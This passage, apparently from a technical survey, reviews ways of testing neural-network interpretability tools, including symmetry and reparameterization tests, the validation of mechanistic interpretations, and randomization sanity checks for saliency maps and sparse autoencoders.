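- Equivariance = the average of s(e(gx), g·e(x)) over all g in G

Attributions should be equivariant, because if the abnormal part of a heartbeat moves, the highlighted part should move with it. A list of the most influential training examples should be invariant, meaning that it stays the same after such a move, and so should a report on whether the input contains some concept. A tool that fully satisfies the relevant relation scores 1.

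Crabbé and van der Schaar tested explanations of networks for heart recordings, molecules, 3D shapes, text and images. Two attribution methods, Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, were not reliably equivariant because their random baselines change under the symmetry. Concept-based methods were invariant only in invariant layers.

These scores can miss faults. For attributions, s is the cosine of the angle between two lists of attribution values, so a method that doubled every attribution on the shifted input would still score 1. Any method can also achieve perfect invariance by averaging its explanations over all of G. Averaging removes an arbitrary dependence on position, but a concept detector that is wrong at every position will still be wrong after averaging.

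The change also has to leave the network's output exactly the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that a network's output can stay almost invariant during training while its gradients lose their equivariance. A small change in a function's values can come with a large change in its slope. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. A low score on a nearly symmetric network may therefore correctly reflect the network's gradients.

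Symmetry also matters for sparse autoencoders, because an ordinary one may need a separate feature for every orientation of the same shape. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) built the symmetry into the tool and tested it on artificial data with planted features. In the harder cases, it recovered these features better than ordinary sparse autoencoders did, even though its reconstructions were worse. This is a good reason not to rank such tools by reconstruction alone. Once a tool has a symmetry built in, testing that symmetry can reveal only coding errors.

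*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability by four symmetries, so that researchers can test for it. One requires that a user who translates the input into familiar terms can predict the model's output. Joshi and colleagues object that the proposal doesn't specify how violating a symmetry leads to practical failures of existing tools. They also worry that favoring symmetries that make sense to people could hide structure that affects the model's behavior.

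### Checking a mechanism step by step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms for claims about mechanism. An interpretation is a readable program with one step for each component of the network. It comes with two translations, one from activations to the program's symbols and one back. For every step, four things must hold with an error rate of at most ε:

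- **Prefix equivalence:** running the network up to this point and translating the activations gives the same symbols as running the program up to this point.
- **Component equivalence:** the same holds for this step alone, starting from the network's own translated activations.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the program replaces the network up to this point, the final output stays the same.
- **Component replaceability:** the final output stays the same if the program replaces only this component.

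The prefix axioms are needed because small errors in separate steps can add up. A tester can estimate all four error rates by running the network and the program on sample inputs, without already knowing a correct interpretation.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas with five variables are satisfiable. In their interpretation, the first layer parses the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer evaluate the formula under different assignments. They compared two descriptions of these neurons. The simpler one, in which a neuron is active if any of certain assignments satisfies the formula, got the neurons' states wrong for up to 30.9% of formulas. A description based on decision trees did so for up to 18.2%. But when the descriptions replaced the neurons, the simpler one changed the network's answer less often, at most 0.29%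 of the time compared with 1.28%. Comparing only outputs would therefore have favored the simpler description, even though it predicted the neurons' states less accurately.

The result can also depend on how closely the symbols have to match. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing interpretation of a network that does modular addition. It matched perfectly when they treated internal states with the same later effects as equal, but the error rate was 100% when they compared one component's values rounded to one decimal place. They regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, so several interpretations might satisfy them.

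### Many perfect explanations of one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the accepted criteria for mechanistic explanations single out one explanation. It uses networks small enough to search exhaustively. One has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be expressed in simple logic in several ways, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x".

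In an XOR network with six hidden neurons, a search for circuits found 85 that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. A second search, for ways to interpret those circuits, found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit in which every neuron's activations consistently matched a logical operation. Together, these give over 45,000 explanations of the network.

Next they started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network using interchange interventions, which replace some activations with those from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed every test, including some for each.

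As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one circuit. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ. However, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that language models also have several circuits with little overlap that reproduce the same behavior.

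Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if a tool may use any translation between activations and the algorithm's variables. A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore means little unless it restricts the translation, for example by requiring it to be linear.

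This affects both differential and metamorphic testing. Two tools may report different circuits for the XOR network that both meet the accepted criteria, just as two correct solvers may return different models of one formula. A metamorphic test can also raise a false alarm. Suppose a tool searches the neurons in numerical order and reports the first perfect circuit it finds. After the tester renumbers the neurons, the tool may find a different one of the 85 first, and the test will then show a violation even though both circuits meet the criteria.

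### Returning a set of explanations

One response is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously but ask researchers to state such goals explicitly. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the tested inputs may not carry over to new ones, because explanations that agree on the tests can disagree on other inputs.

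One proposal is to treat the answer as an equivalence class, the set of all explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. How small this set must be depends on the task. Steering a model toward refusing may only require knowing which group of directions in the activations is involved, while editing a single piece of knowledge may require knowing each direction separately.

If a tool returns every circuit that meets its criteria, it must return exactly the same circuits after the network is renumbered, under their new numbers. Let S(N) be the set of circuits the tool returns for network N, and let π be the renumbering. The relation is then S(πN) = πS(N). A tool that returns only one circuit may pick a different one after the renumbering, so the tester can check each circuit against the criteria without requiring the two to match.

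A list of 45,000 explanations would be of little use, so a tool would have to report what they have in common, which may not be much. A tool could also avoid missing a valid circuit by returning every conceivable one, just as a verifier can stay sound by always returning "unknown". A tester should therefore check that the returned set leaves out circuits that fail the criteria.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without trying to state what it is. Their method makes variants of each network that should work the same way as the original, then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If they aren't, it treats the two networks as equivalent.

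Sun and Toneva devised six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. On a similarity scale where 1 means indistinguishable, networks that sort the list scored 0.01 on average against networks that count its entries. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with one another. Someone therefore still has to decide how similar two mechanisms must be before a tool is required to give the same report for both.

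## Testing invariance when a network is reparameterized

Someone had to design the two maximum networks by hand, but a tester can make an equivalent pair from any trained network by reparameterizing it, which means changing its weights in a way that provably leaves every output the same. The tester then runs the interpretability tool on both versions and compares the reports. The reports must either stay the same or change to match the reparameterization, depending on what they are supposed to describe.

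### Permuting and scaling neurons

The simplest reparameterization reorders the neurons in a layer. An MLP computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ acts on each neuron separately. If P is a permutation matrix, replacing W₁ with PW₁ and b₁ with Pb₁ reorders the activations, and replacing W₂ with W₂Pᵀ reorders the columns of W₂ to match. The output stays the same because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

If σ is ReLU, a tester can also scale neurons, because ReLU(bz) = b·ReLU(z) for any positive number b. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by b multiplies its activation by b, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1/b cancels the effect.

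Suppose two ReLU neurons have activations 2 and 3 on some input, and both have an outgoing weight of 1. Together they add 5 to the output. The tester then scales the first neuron by 10.

| | Neuron 1, before | Neuron 1, after | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Outgoing weight | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Contribution to the output | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The reparameterization makes neuron 1's activation ten times larger on every input, but the network still computes the same function. A tool that ranks neurons by activation puts neuron 2 first before the change and neuron 1 first afterward, while a ranking by contribution stays the same. Activations are still fine for comparing inputs to the same neuron. The same texts activate neuron 1 most, so any label that a tool derives from those texts is also unchanged.

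Many language models use smooth functions in place of ReLU, and the scaling rule fails for most of them. But many also have gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of a nonlinear part and a linear part. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, points out that you can multiply the linear part by any nonzero number, even a negative one, and divide the outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output.

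### Rotating the residual stream

A tester can also rotate the residual stream, a transformer's list of d numbers (coordinates) for each token, as long as everything that reads from it or writes to it changes accordingly. A rotation here means a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, which preserves lengths and angles. (This definition includes reflections.) Write h for the stream. Ignoring normalization for now, the change takes four steps:

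1. Multiply the stream's starting values by Q, so that it begins as Qh.
2. Replace the input weights W of every attention and MLP block with WQᵀ. The block then computes WQᵀQh = Wh, as it did before.
3. Multiply every block's output weights and output constants by Q. The block now adds a rotated version of what it used to add, so the stream is still Q times its old value.
4. Replace the final weights, which turn the stream into scores for the next token, in the same way as the input weights.

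The attention patterns and the MLP activations are then the same as before, and only the stream between the blocks is different.

Most transformers, however, normalize the stream before each block reads it. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides h by its length, up to a constant factor, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Rotating h doesn't change its length, so the division can come before or after the rotation. The gains can differ between coordinates, so the order in which they and the rotation are applied matters. The tester can avoid this problem by first combining the gains and the input weights into one matrix. Any rotation then leaves the network's output unchanged, provided the weights are adjusted to match. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* and used it to make language models smaller.

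LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate. For h = (1, 1), this gives (0, 0). If we first rotate (1, 1) by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), subtracting the mean gives (√2/2, −√2/2), whereas any rotation of (0, 0) is still (0, 0). The results differ because subtracting the mean removes the part of h that points in the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1). Rotating before or after the subtraction gives the same result only if the rotation leaves that direction fixed or exactly reverses it. The other d − 1 dimensions can still rotate freely. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by moving the mean subtraction into the preceding weights, which converts LayerNorm to RMSNorm.

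If the tester leaves the gains in place, far fewer changes are possible. Sweeney proves that with RMSNorm, the tester can then only reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of any of them, provided no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network. Sweeney found no such pair in five public models. With LayerNorm, the tester can reorder the coordinates but can only flip all their signs at once.

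Using the wrong class of changes would produce false alarms, because the changed network would differ from the original. When Sweeney applied permitted changes to seven models, no output score moved by more than 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved scores by as much as 106. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes a different exact rescaling of the stream. According to that paper, the rescaling has to be checked with 32-bit numbers, because rounding in a common 16-bit format causes a drift of about 3%, which would hide whether the change was exact.

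Sweeney then applied permitted changes to check reports that name coordinates. In four language models, a standard attribution method listed the stream's ten most important coordinates before and after the change. The two lists shared no coordinate numbers, but all ten matched once Sweeney translated the new numbers back, so the method passes an equivariance test. No such translation exists for a general rotation, because it mixes the coordinates. For example, a rotation can turn a stream of (3, 4) into (5, 0), and neither new coordinate corresponds to the old second one.

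Rotated models also exist outside such tests. *QuaRot* (2024) describes a method that rotates language models so that they can run with 4-bit numbers.

### Sharpness and saliency maps

The best-known early use of this kind of test examined the popular explanation that neural networks do well on new data when they lie at flat minima and poorly when they lie at sharp ones. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely increase the loss (the error that training minimizes). In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that scaling ReLU neurons can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, by several common measures, without changing the function the network computes.

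Suppose a network with two weights computes w₂·ReLU(w₁x) and should output 1 for x = 1. For positive weights, the squared-error loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero at both (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The network computes the same function at both points, but the curvature of the loss with respect to w₂ is 2w₁², which is 2 at the first point and 200 at the second.

Dinh and colleagues also considered defining flatness as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. By this definition, every minimum of a ReLU network is infinitely flat, so the measure passes the invariance test but can't distinguish a good network from a bad one.

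This shows that these measures can't explain performance by themselves, and researchers responded by developing sharpness measures that scaling doesn't change. Flatness could still correlate with performance in networks that ordinary training produces, since training may never produce weights as lopsided as (10, 0.1). The evidence on flatness itself is mixed. In the experiments in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), both the best and the worst networks were at sharp minima.

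Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, applied a similar test to saliency maps, attributions that highlight an image's important pixels. They added a constant m to every input and adjusted the first layer to compensate. This isn't quite a reparameterization, since the inputs change too. A neuron that computed w·x + b now receives x + m, and changing its bias to b − w·m keeps its output the same: w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b. Their network classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same images with values from −1 to 0.

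Plain gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, gave different ones. A pixel with a gradient of 1 and a value of 0.9 in the first version gets an attribution of 0.9 there and −0.1 in the second. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation also differed. Those from integrated gradients differed when the baseline was all zeros but not when it was a black image. Kindermans and colleagues then added an image of a checkered box instead of a constant gray level, and the box appeared in the maps from integrated gradients with either baseline.

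Some of these violations arguably come from the test. Integrated gradients takes a baseline as an input, and a baseline of zeros is a black image in the first version but a white one in the second. A tester should expect different maps, because one compares the image with black and the other compares it with white. If the tester shifts the baseline by m along with the image, integrated gradients gives the same map for any m, because the difference between the image and the baseline stays the same. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't allow this correction. It always uses zero as the reference point, so the map depends on the arbitrary choice of pixel encoding.

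### A component count that depends on the coordinates

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind on language models. The tool it tests is meant to detect whether a passage contains the evidence for answering a question. The tool finds the main directions in which the model's activations for the passage vary, then measures how much of the activations for the correct answer lies along those directions. If this score exceeds a threshold, it classifies the passage as containing the evidence.

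The tool has to decide how many directions, or components, to keep. It uses a statistical method called parallel analysis:

1. Put the activations in a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, and compute how much they vary along each component.
2. Shuffle each column separately. This keeps each coordinate's values but destroys the relationships between coordinates.
3. Compute the components of the shuffled table, and repeat this 50 times.
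4. Starting with the largest component, keep each one that varies more than its counterpart does in 95% of the shuffled tables. Stop at the first that doesn't.

Rotating the stream doesn't change how much the real activations vary along their components, but it does change the shuffled tables. Suppose the activations have two coordinates and vary along a single line, with a variance of 4. If the line coincides with the first coordinate, the largest component still has a variance of 4 after shuffling, so the real one doesn't exceed it and the method keeps no components. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each coordinate has a variance of 2 and the two are perfectly correlated. Shuffling destroys the correlation, so the largest shuffled component has a variance a little over 2 if there are enough tokens. The real one still has a variance of 4, so the method keeps it.

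Karasan proves that no procedure using only the activations, however it shuffles them, can simultaneously preserve every coordinate's values, remove the correlations between coordinates, and follow every rotation correctly. The proof needs all rotations, so it covers RMSNorm but not LayerNorm. For LayerNorm, Karasan constructs a separate example in which the count changes.

The experiment used five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Four have RMSNorm, and Karasan rotated them without restriction. The fifth, Pythia-1B, has LayerNorm, so its rotations kept the all-ones direction fixed. Five rotations per model and three sets of questions gave 75 comparisons. Each covered 50 questions, with one passage that contained the evidence and one that didn't.

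Before measuring anything, Karasan checked all 25 rotated models on ten prompts. The rotated models produced exactly the same text as the originals, and the log-probabilities of fixed answers differed by less than 0.0001.

| Result in the median comparison | Share | Range over the 75 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with a changed component count | 79% | 59–100% |
| Passages with a changed decision | 26% | 0–44% |
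| Questions where the two passages swapped rank | 10% | 2–24% |

The typical count was 39, and counts usually changed by only a few, but this was enough to change many decisions. Part of the 26% may be due to the threshold, which Karasan chose for the original model and kept after the rotation. If a rotation moved most scores in the same direction, choosing a new threshold would undo some of the changes. The swaps in rank don't depend on a threshold, so the 10% figure is a more cautious estimate of the rotation's effect.

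To check whether random shuffling alone could explain the changes seen after rotation, Karasan reran the tool on the four unrotated RMSNorm models with a new seed. None of the 1,200 decisions changed, and only 74 component counts did. Rotation changed a median of 29% of decisions for the same models and questions. The control used only one extra seed, but the difference is large.

The tool also rescales each coordinate to the same variance before counting components. That step depends on the coordinates too, so Karasan left it out to isolate the effect of shuffling. The variation along the real components was then the same before and after rotation, apart from rounding, yet 1,141 of 1,200 counts changed. None of the 72 combinations of settings tried, including more shuffles and stricter cutoffs, solved the problem.

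Karasan also built two alternative scores from lengths and dot products, which no rotation can change. Under rotation, these scores changed by less than 0.0000001. They were about as good as the original score at distinguishing a passage with the evidence from one without it. The median probability of ranking the two passages correctly was 0.703 for the original and 0.697 and 0.712 for the alternatives, so the dependence on coordinates brought no apparent benefit. However, the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer did almost as well (0.689), and computing it doesn't require access to activations. The alternatives pass the invariance test, but there is little evidence that they provide more information than the model's outputs.

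### Metrics computed from the weights alone

Some tools evaluate a network without running it on data. The best known fits a curve to the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The fit gives a number, alpha, that describes how quickly eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger. According to the metric's developers, well-trained layers have an alpha between 2 and 6, and higher values indicate too little training. Other researchers have used alpha to decide how much to prune each layer and when to stop training.

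Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, first apply the scaling argument from Dinh and colleagues. Multiplying one layer by b and dividing the next by b multiplies the first layer's eigenvalues by b². Any metric that depends on the size of the eigenvalues, such as the largest one or their sum, can therefore take any positive value while the network still computes the same function. Rescaling leaves alpha unchanged because alpha depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues.

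To test alpha, they instead reset single layers to their values from before training, or gave them new random values, because training seems to matter little for some layers. In 100 small networks that classify handwritten digits, resetting one of the three middle layers lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, from about 97%, but many of these layers then had an alpha far above 6. Giving any layer new random values reduced accuracy to chance and produced alphas similar to those after a reset. In Pythia-1B, alpha originally averaged 4.8, and after a reset the average for each type of layer was between 22 and 29.

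This second change preserves the function only approximately. Resetting a layer lowered Pythia-1B's next-token accuracy from 47.7% to an average of between 33% and 43%, depending on the type of layer. Even in the digit networks, where accuracy barely fell, the loss rose by about 0.3, so the networks gave the right answers noticeably lower probabilities. Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the function is only approximately preserved, and show that networks with similar accuracy also tend to make similar predictions. But because the function has changed somewhat, a tester can't treat every change in the report as a violation.

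Another objection is that alpha is supposed to measure how well a layer is trained. A layer with its starting values is untrained, whether or not the network needs it, so an alpha above 6 may be correct. (Researchers also randomize layers to destroy what a network has learned, and in those tests a tool's report should change.) The test is fair only for checking the stronger claim that alpha predicts how well the whole network performs.

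Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested that stronger claim with experiments that don't rely on preserving a network's function. They trained networks on digits while holding alpha at 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20 in every layer, and all three groups reached similar accuracy. They also found that about 17% of untrained layers of one common size had an alpha between 2 and 6. A good alpha therefore seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a good network. However, the training experiment used only small networks, and holding alpha fixed lowered their accuracy by several points.

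Alpha can also be tested exactly by scaling each ReLU neuron by a different factor. Take a layer with two neurons whose incoming weights are (1, 0) and (0, 2). The eigenvalues are 1 and 4. Scaling both neurons by 10 gives 100 and 400, so the ratio is still 4. Scaling only the first gives 100 and 4, a ratio of 25, which lowers the estimate of alpha from 1.44 to 0.62 by the standard formula that Mason-Williams and colleagues cite. Two eigenvalues are far too few for a serious fit, but the same can happen in a large layer. If alpha is meant only for weights as training leaves them, its defenders would have to explain why it should be informative for those weights and not for others that compute the same function.

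### Sparse autoencoders and circuit finders

Researchers have measured very little about how sparse autoencoders and circuit finders behave under rotation, but part of the answer can be derived with algebra. A sparse autoencoder minimizes ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. If a rotation Q changes the activations h to Qh and the dictionary W to QW, the reconstruction error becomes Q(h − Wz), which has the same length, and the feature strengths z don't change. Sweeney proves this for reordered coordinates and flipped signs, and the same argument works for any rotation. So for every dictionary of the original model, there is an equally good one for the rotated model, with the same features active on the same texts.

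Training might not find that dictionary, because popular methods such as Adam adjust the step size separately for each weight, which makes the path of training depend on the coordinates. To measure the effect, one could train several autoencoders on the original activations and several on the rotated ones, then check whether features differ more between the two groups than within them. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

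*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows that rotating the list of features inside a simple linear autoencoder leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Reconstruction therefore can't determine which features are right, and only the sparsity penalty favors some over others. For example, rotating feature strengths of (5, 0) into (3, 4) raises the penalty from 5λ to 7λ. A probe that uses all the features works as well after the rotation as before, but one that uses only a few may not.

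The closest experiment on sparse autoencoders compares models trained from different random starting weights. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an autoencoder on one copy of Pythia-70m and applied it to others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two models' activations, the autoencoder captured 85% to 99% of the variation. Separately trained models don't compute exactly the same function, so this isn't a reparameterization test. But it suggests that ordinary training produces rotations of the stream, which makes them harder to dismiss as artificial.

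The pattern may not extend to models that differ in more than their random start. Sweeney fitted a rotation between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two generations of the same model family, and it explained only about 15% of the variation on new text.

Many circuit finders should pass a rotation test because of how they measure importance. Their circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, and they replace a component's output, for instance with its average over many inputs, to see how the model's answer changes. Rotating the residual stream rotates the output and the average in the same way, so the effect of the replacement stays the same. A failure would suggest a coding error or rounding that moved a component across the cutoff for inclusion. A finder that treats single coordinates of the stream as components could fail even without these errors, because rotation mixes the coordinates.

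Existing studies of circuit stability have varied things other than the network's parameterization. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies the analyst's choices, such as how to score a circuit and how large it may be, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) varies the examples given to the circuit finder. Either change could alter the correct circuit, whereas an exact rotation is guaranteed to preserve it when circuits are made of whole heads and MLPs.

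## Testing consistency when a network is edited in a known way

An edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photograph, would pass every test that changes a network's weights but not its function, because its output doesn't depend on the network. For the same reason, it can't explain anything about the network. To expose a tool like this, a tester has to change what the network computes and check that the tool's output changes too. Testers can predict that change much more exactly for some edits than for others.

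| Edit | What the report should do |
|---|---|
| Replace the trained weights with random ones | Lose whatever depended on training |
| Remove a component | Change if the network was using the component |
| Add a component that nothing uses | Leave it out of the mechanism |
| Install a known mechanism or behavior | Describe it, and locate it correctly |

Randomizing the weights is a weak test, because a tool that printed random numbers would also give a different report each time. Installing a known mechanism in the network comes close to planting an answer for the tool to find, like the hidden counterexamples used to test verifiers.

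### Saliency maps of randomized networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran the best-known tests of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked reasonable, but Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

In their first test, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random values one layer at a time, from the output to the input, and computed a new map after each step. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so there was no real relationship between images and labels for a map to show. The network memorized the labels of over 95% of its training images but did no better than guessing on new images.

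Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided BackProp failed. It computes gradients but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which gives cleaner maps. These maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. With shuffled labels they changed visibly but still highlighted most of the digit in an image, so a user could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

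For integrated gradients and for gradients multiplied by the input, the verdict depends on how one measures similarity. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. The trained network's gradients are 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.4, and the randomized network's are −0.1, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying by the input gives these maps:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
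| Trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| Randomized network | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.16 |

Both maps highlight pixels 3 and 4, but only because the other two pixels are zero. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from lowest to highest, is 0.78 if we ignore the signs and −1 if we keep them. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar split on real images. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. When they ignored the signs, it stayed much higher, and one could still make out the bird in a photograph after they randomized several blocks of layers. The comparison should match how people use the map, so it should ignore signs if the display shows only the size of each attribution.

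Other measures can also disagree. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier. When the test randomized the classifier's final layer, the rank correlation fell more steeply than the ordinary correlation.

### What a failed randomization test means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome also depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing else for a network to respond to. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same. The two maps are then similar even if the method works perfectly.

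They therefore designed tasks where the right map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, and trained one network to identify the addition and another the digit. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the relevant object in both tasks, and its maps for random networks looked clearly different. On this revised test, it did as well as plain gradients.

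This refutes the general claim that Guided BackProp is independent of the network. But for ordinary photographs, its map would still look much the same if the network had learned nothing, so a user can't learn from the map what the training achieved, even if the map happens to be right. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the revised test may be too weak to show which methods are better.

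The order of randomization also matters. Binder and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that randomizing from the output downward leaves the lower layers trained. Channels in those layers that respond strongly to an image still do so, and they are likely to have a large influence on the output even through random upper layers, so a correct map should stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps score well on the test. Hedström and colleagues then proposed averaging over noisy copies of the input to reduce the effect of noise. They also proposed a second version of the test, which randomizes the whole network and measures whether the map becomes more complex, without measuring its similarity to the original.

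The choice of random numbers can affect the test result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomization increased one measure of explanation error, but notes that the increase depends on the randomization technique.

All these objections concern how much a correct report should change, which the original tests did not specify. On a small network, a tester could determine this by altering each pixel in turn and recording the effect on the output, before and after randomization. If those effects stay similar, the map should also stay similar.

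### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied weight randomization to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They made versions of Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random weights and trained autoencoders on the activations of both the original and randomized models. As a control, they fed a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different representation each time.

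A language model then labeled a sample of features from each autoencoder. To score a label, the researchers showed a language model texts with certain words marked and asked whether those words activate the feature. For the largest Pythia model, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower.

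A random transformer still gives each word a consistent representation, so "active on the word *the*" can be a true description of what happens inside it, and the autoencoders did not necessarily invent these features. Heap and colleagues accept this. The score measures whether a label predicts when a feature is active, and simple features are easy to label. They also measured how many different words activate each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few, a difference the standard scores did not capture. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the labeling procedure.

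Randomization makes a much bigger difference when the features require computation. A transformer trained on chess moves has to compute where the pieces are, because no single move gives the whole position. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an attempt to reconstruct the board from autoencoder features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best autoencoders scored 0.85 for the trained transformer and 0.01 for a random one.

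That experiment also shows how a score can rise for the wrong reason. In the first layer, where there was little information about the board, the reconstruction score was still 0.52. Most of this came from pieces that hadn't moved, whose positions were easy to guess. Leaving out pieces on their starting squares reduced the score to 0.01.

### Randomizing part of the autoencoder

A tester can also keep the trained network and randomize part of the tool. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether autoencoders with random parts would score worse on the usual measures.

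The first experiment tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. Some directions occurred far more often than others, as features in real models seem to. Each design explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

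A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. However, the artificial activations contained no noise, so the true features would have explained all of the variance, and a score of 71% was a sign that something was wrong. With real activations, nobody knows how high the score should be, so it is harder to tell when a score is too low.

Next, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared normal autoencoders with three partly random baselines. The first had fixed random directions. The second started with random directions and could adjust each only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The third had a random encoder, with only its thresholds trained.

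They report that the baselines nearly matched normal autoencoders on three measures:

- **Interpretability** (0.87 against 0.90): how accurately a language model can predict from a feature's label which texts activate it.
- **Probing** (0.69 against 0.72): how accurately the best single feature classifies texts, for instance by sentiment. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **Editing** (0.73 against 0.72): whether swapping features can make the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts about Paris alone.

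These figures come from the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did that well on all of them. The table shows one autoencoder design in one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Slightly adjustable directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
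| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained autoencoder explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, which covered every design and layer with repeated runs. It was significantly better at probing in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20, though often by a small margin.

The baselines also learn a good deal from the data. In the first two, the encoder trains normally. A "slightly adjustable" decoder can also change more than the phrase suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma's residual stream, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but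 it could still move a long way toward one.

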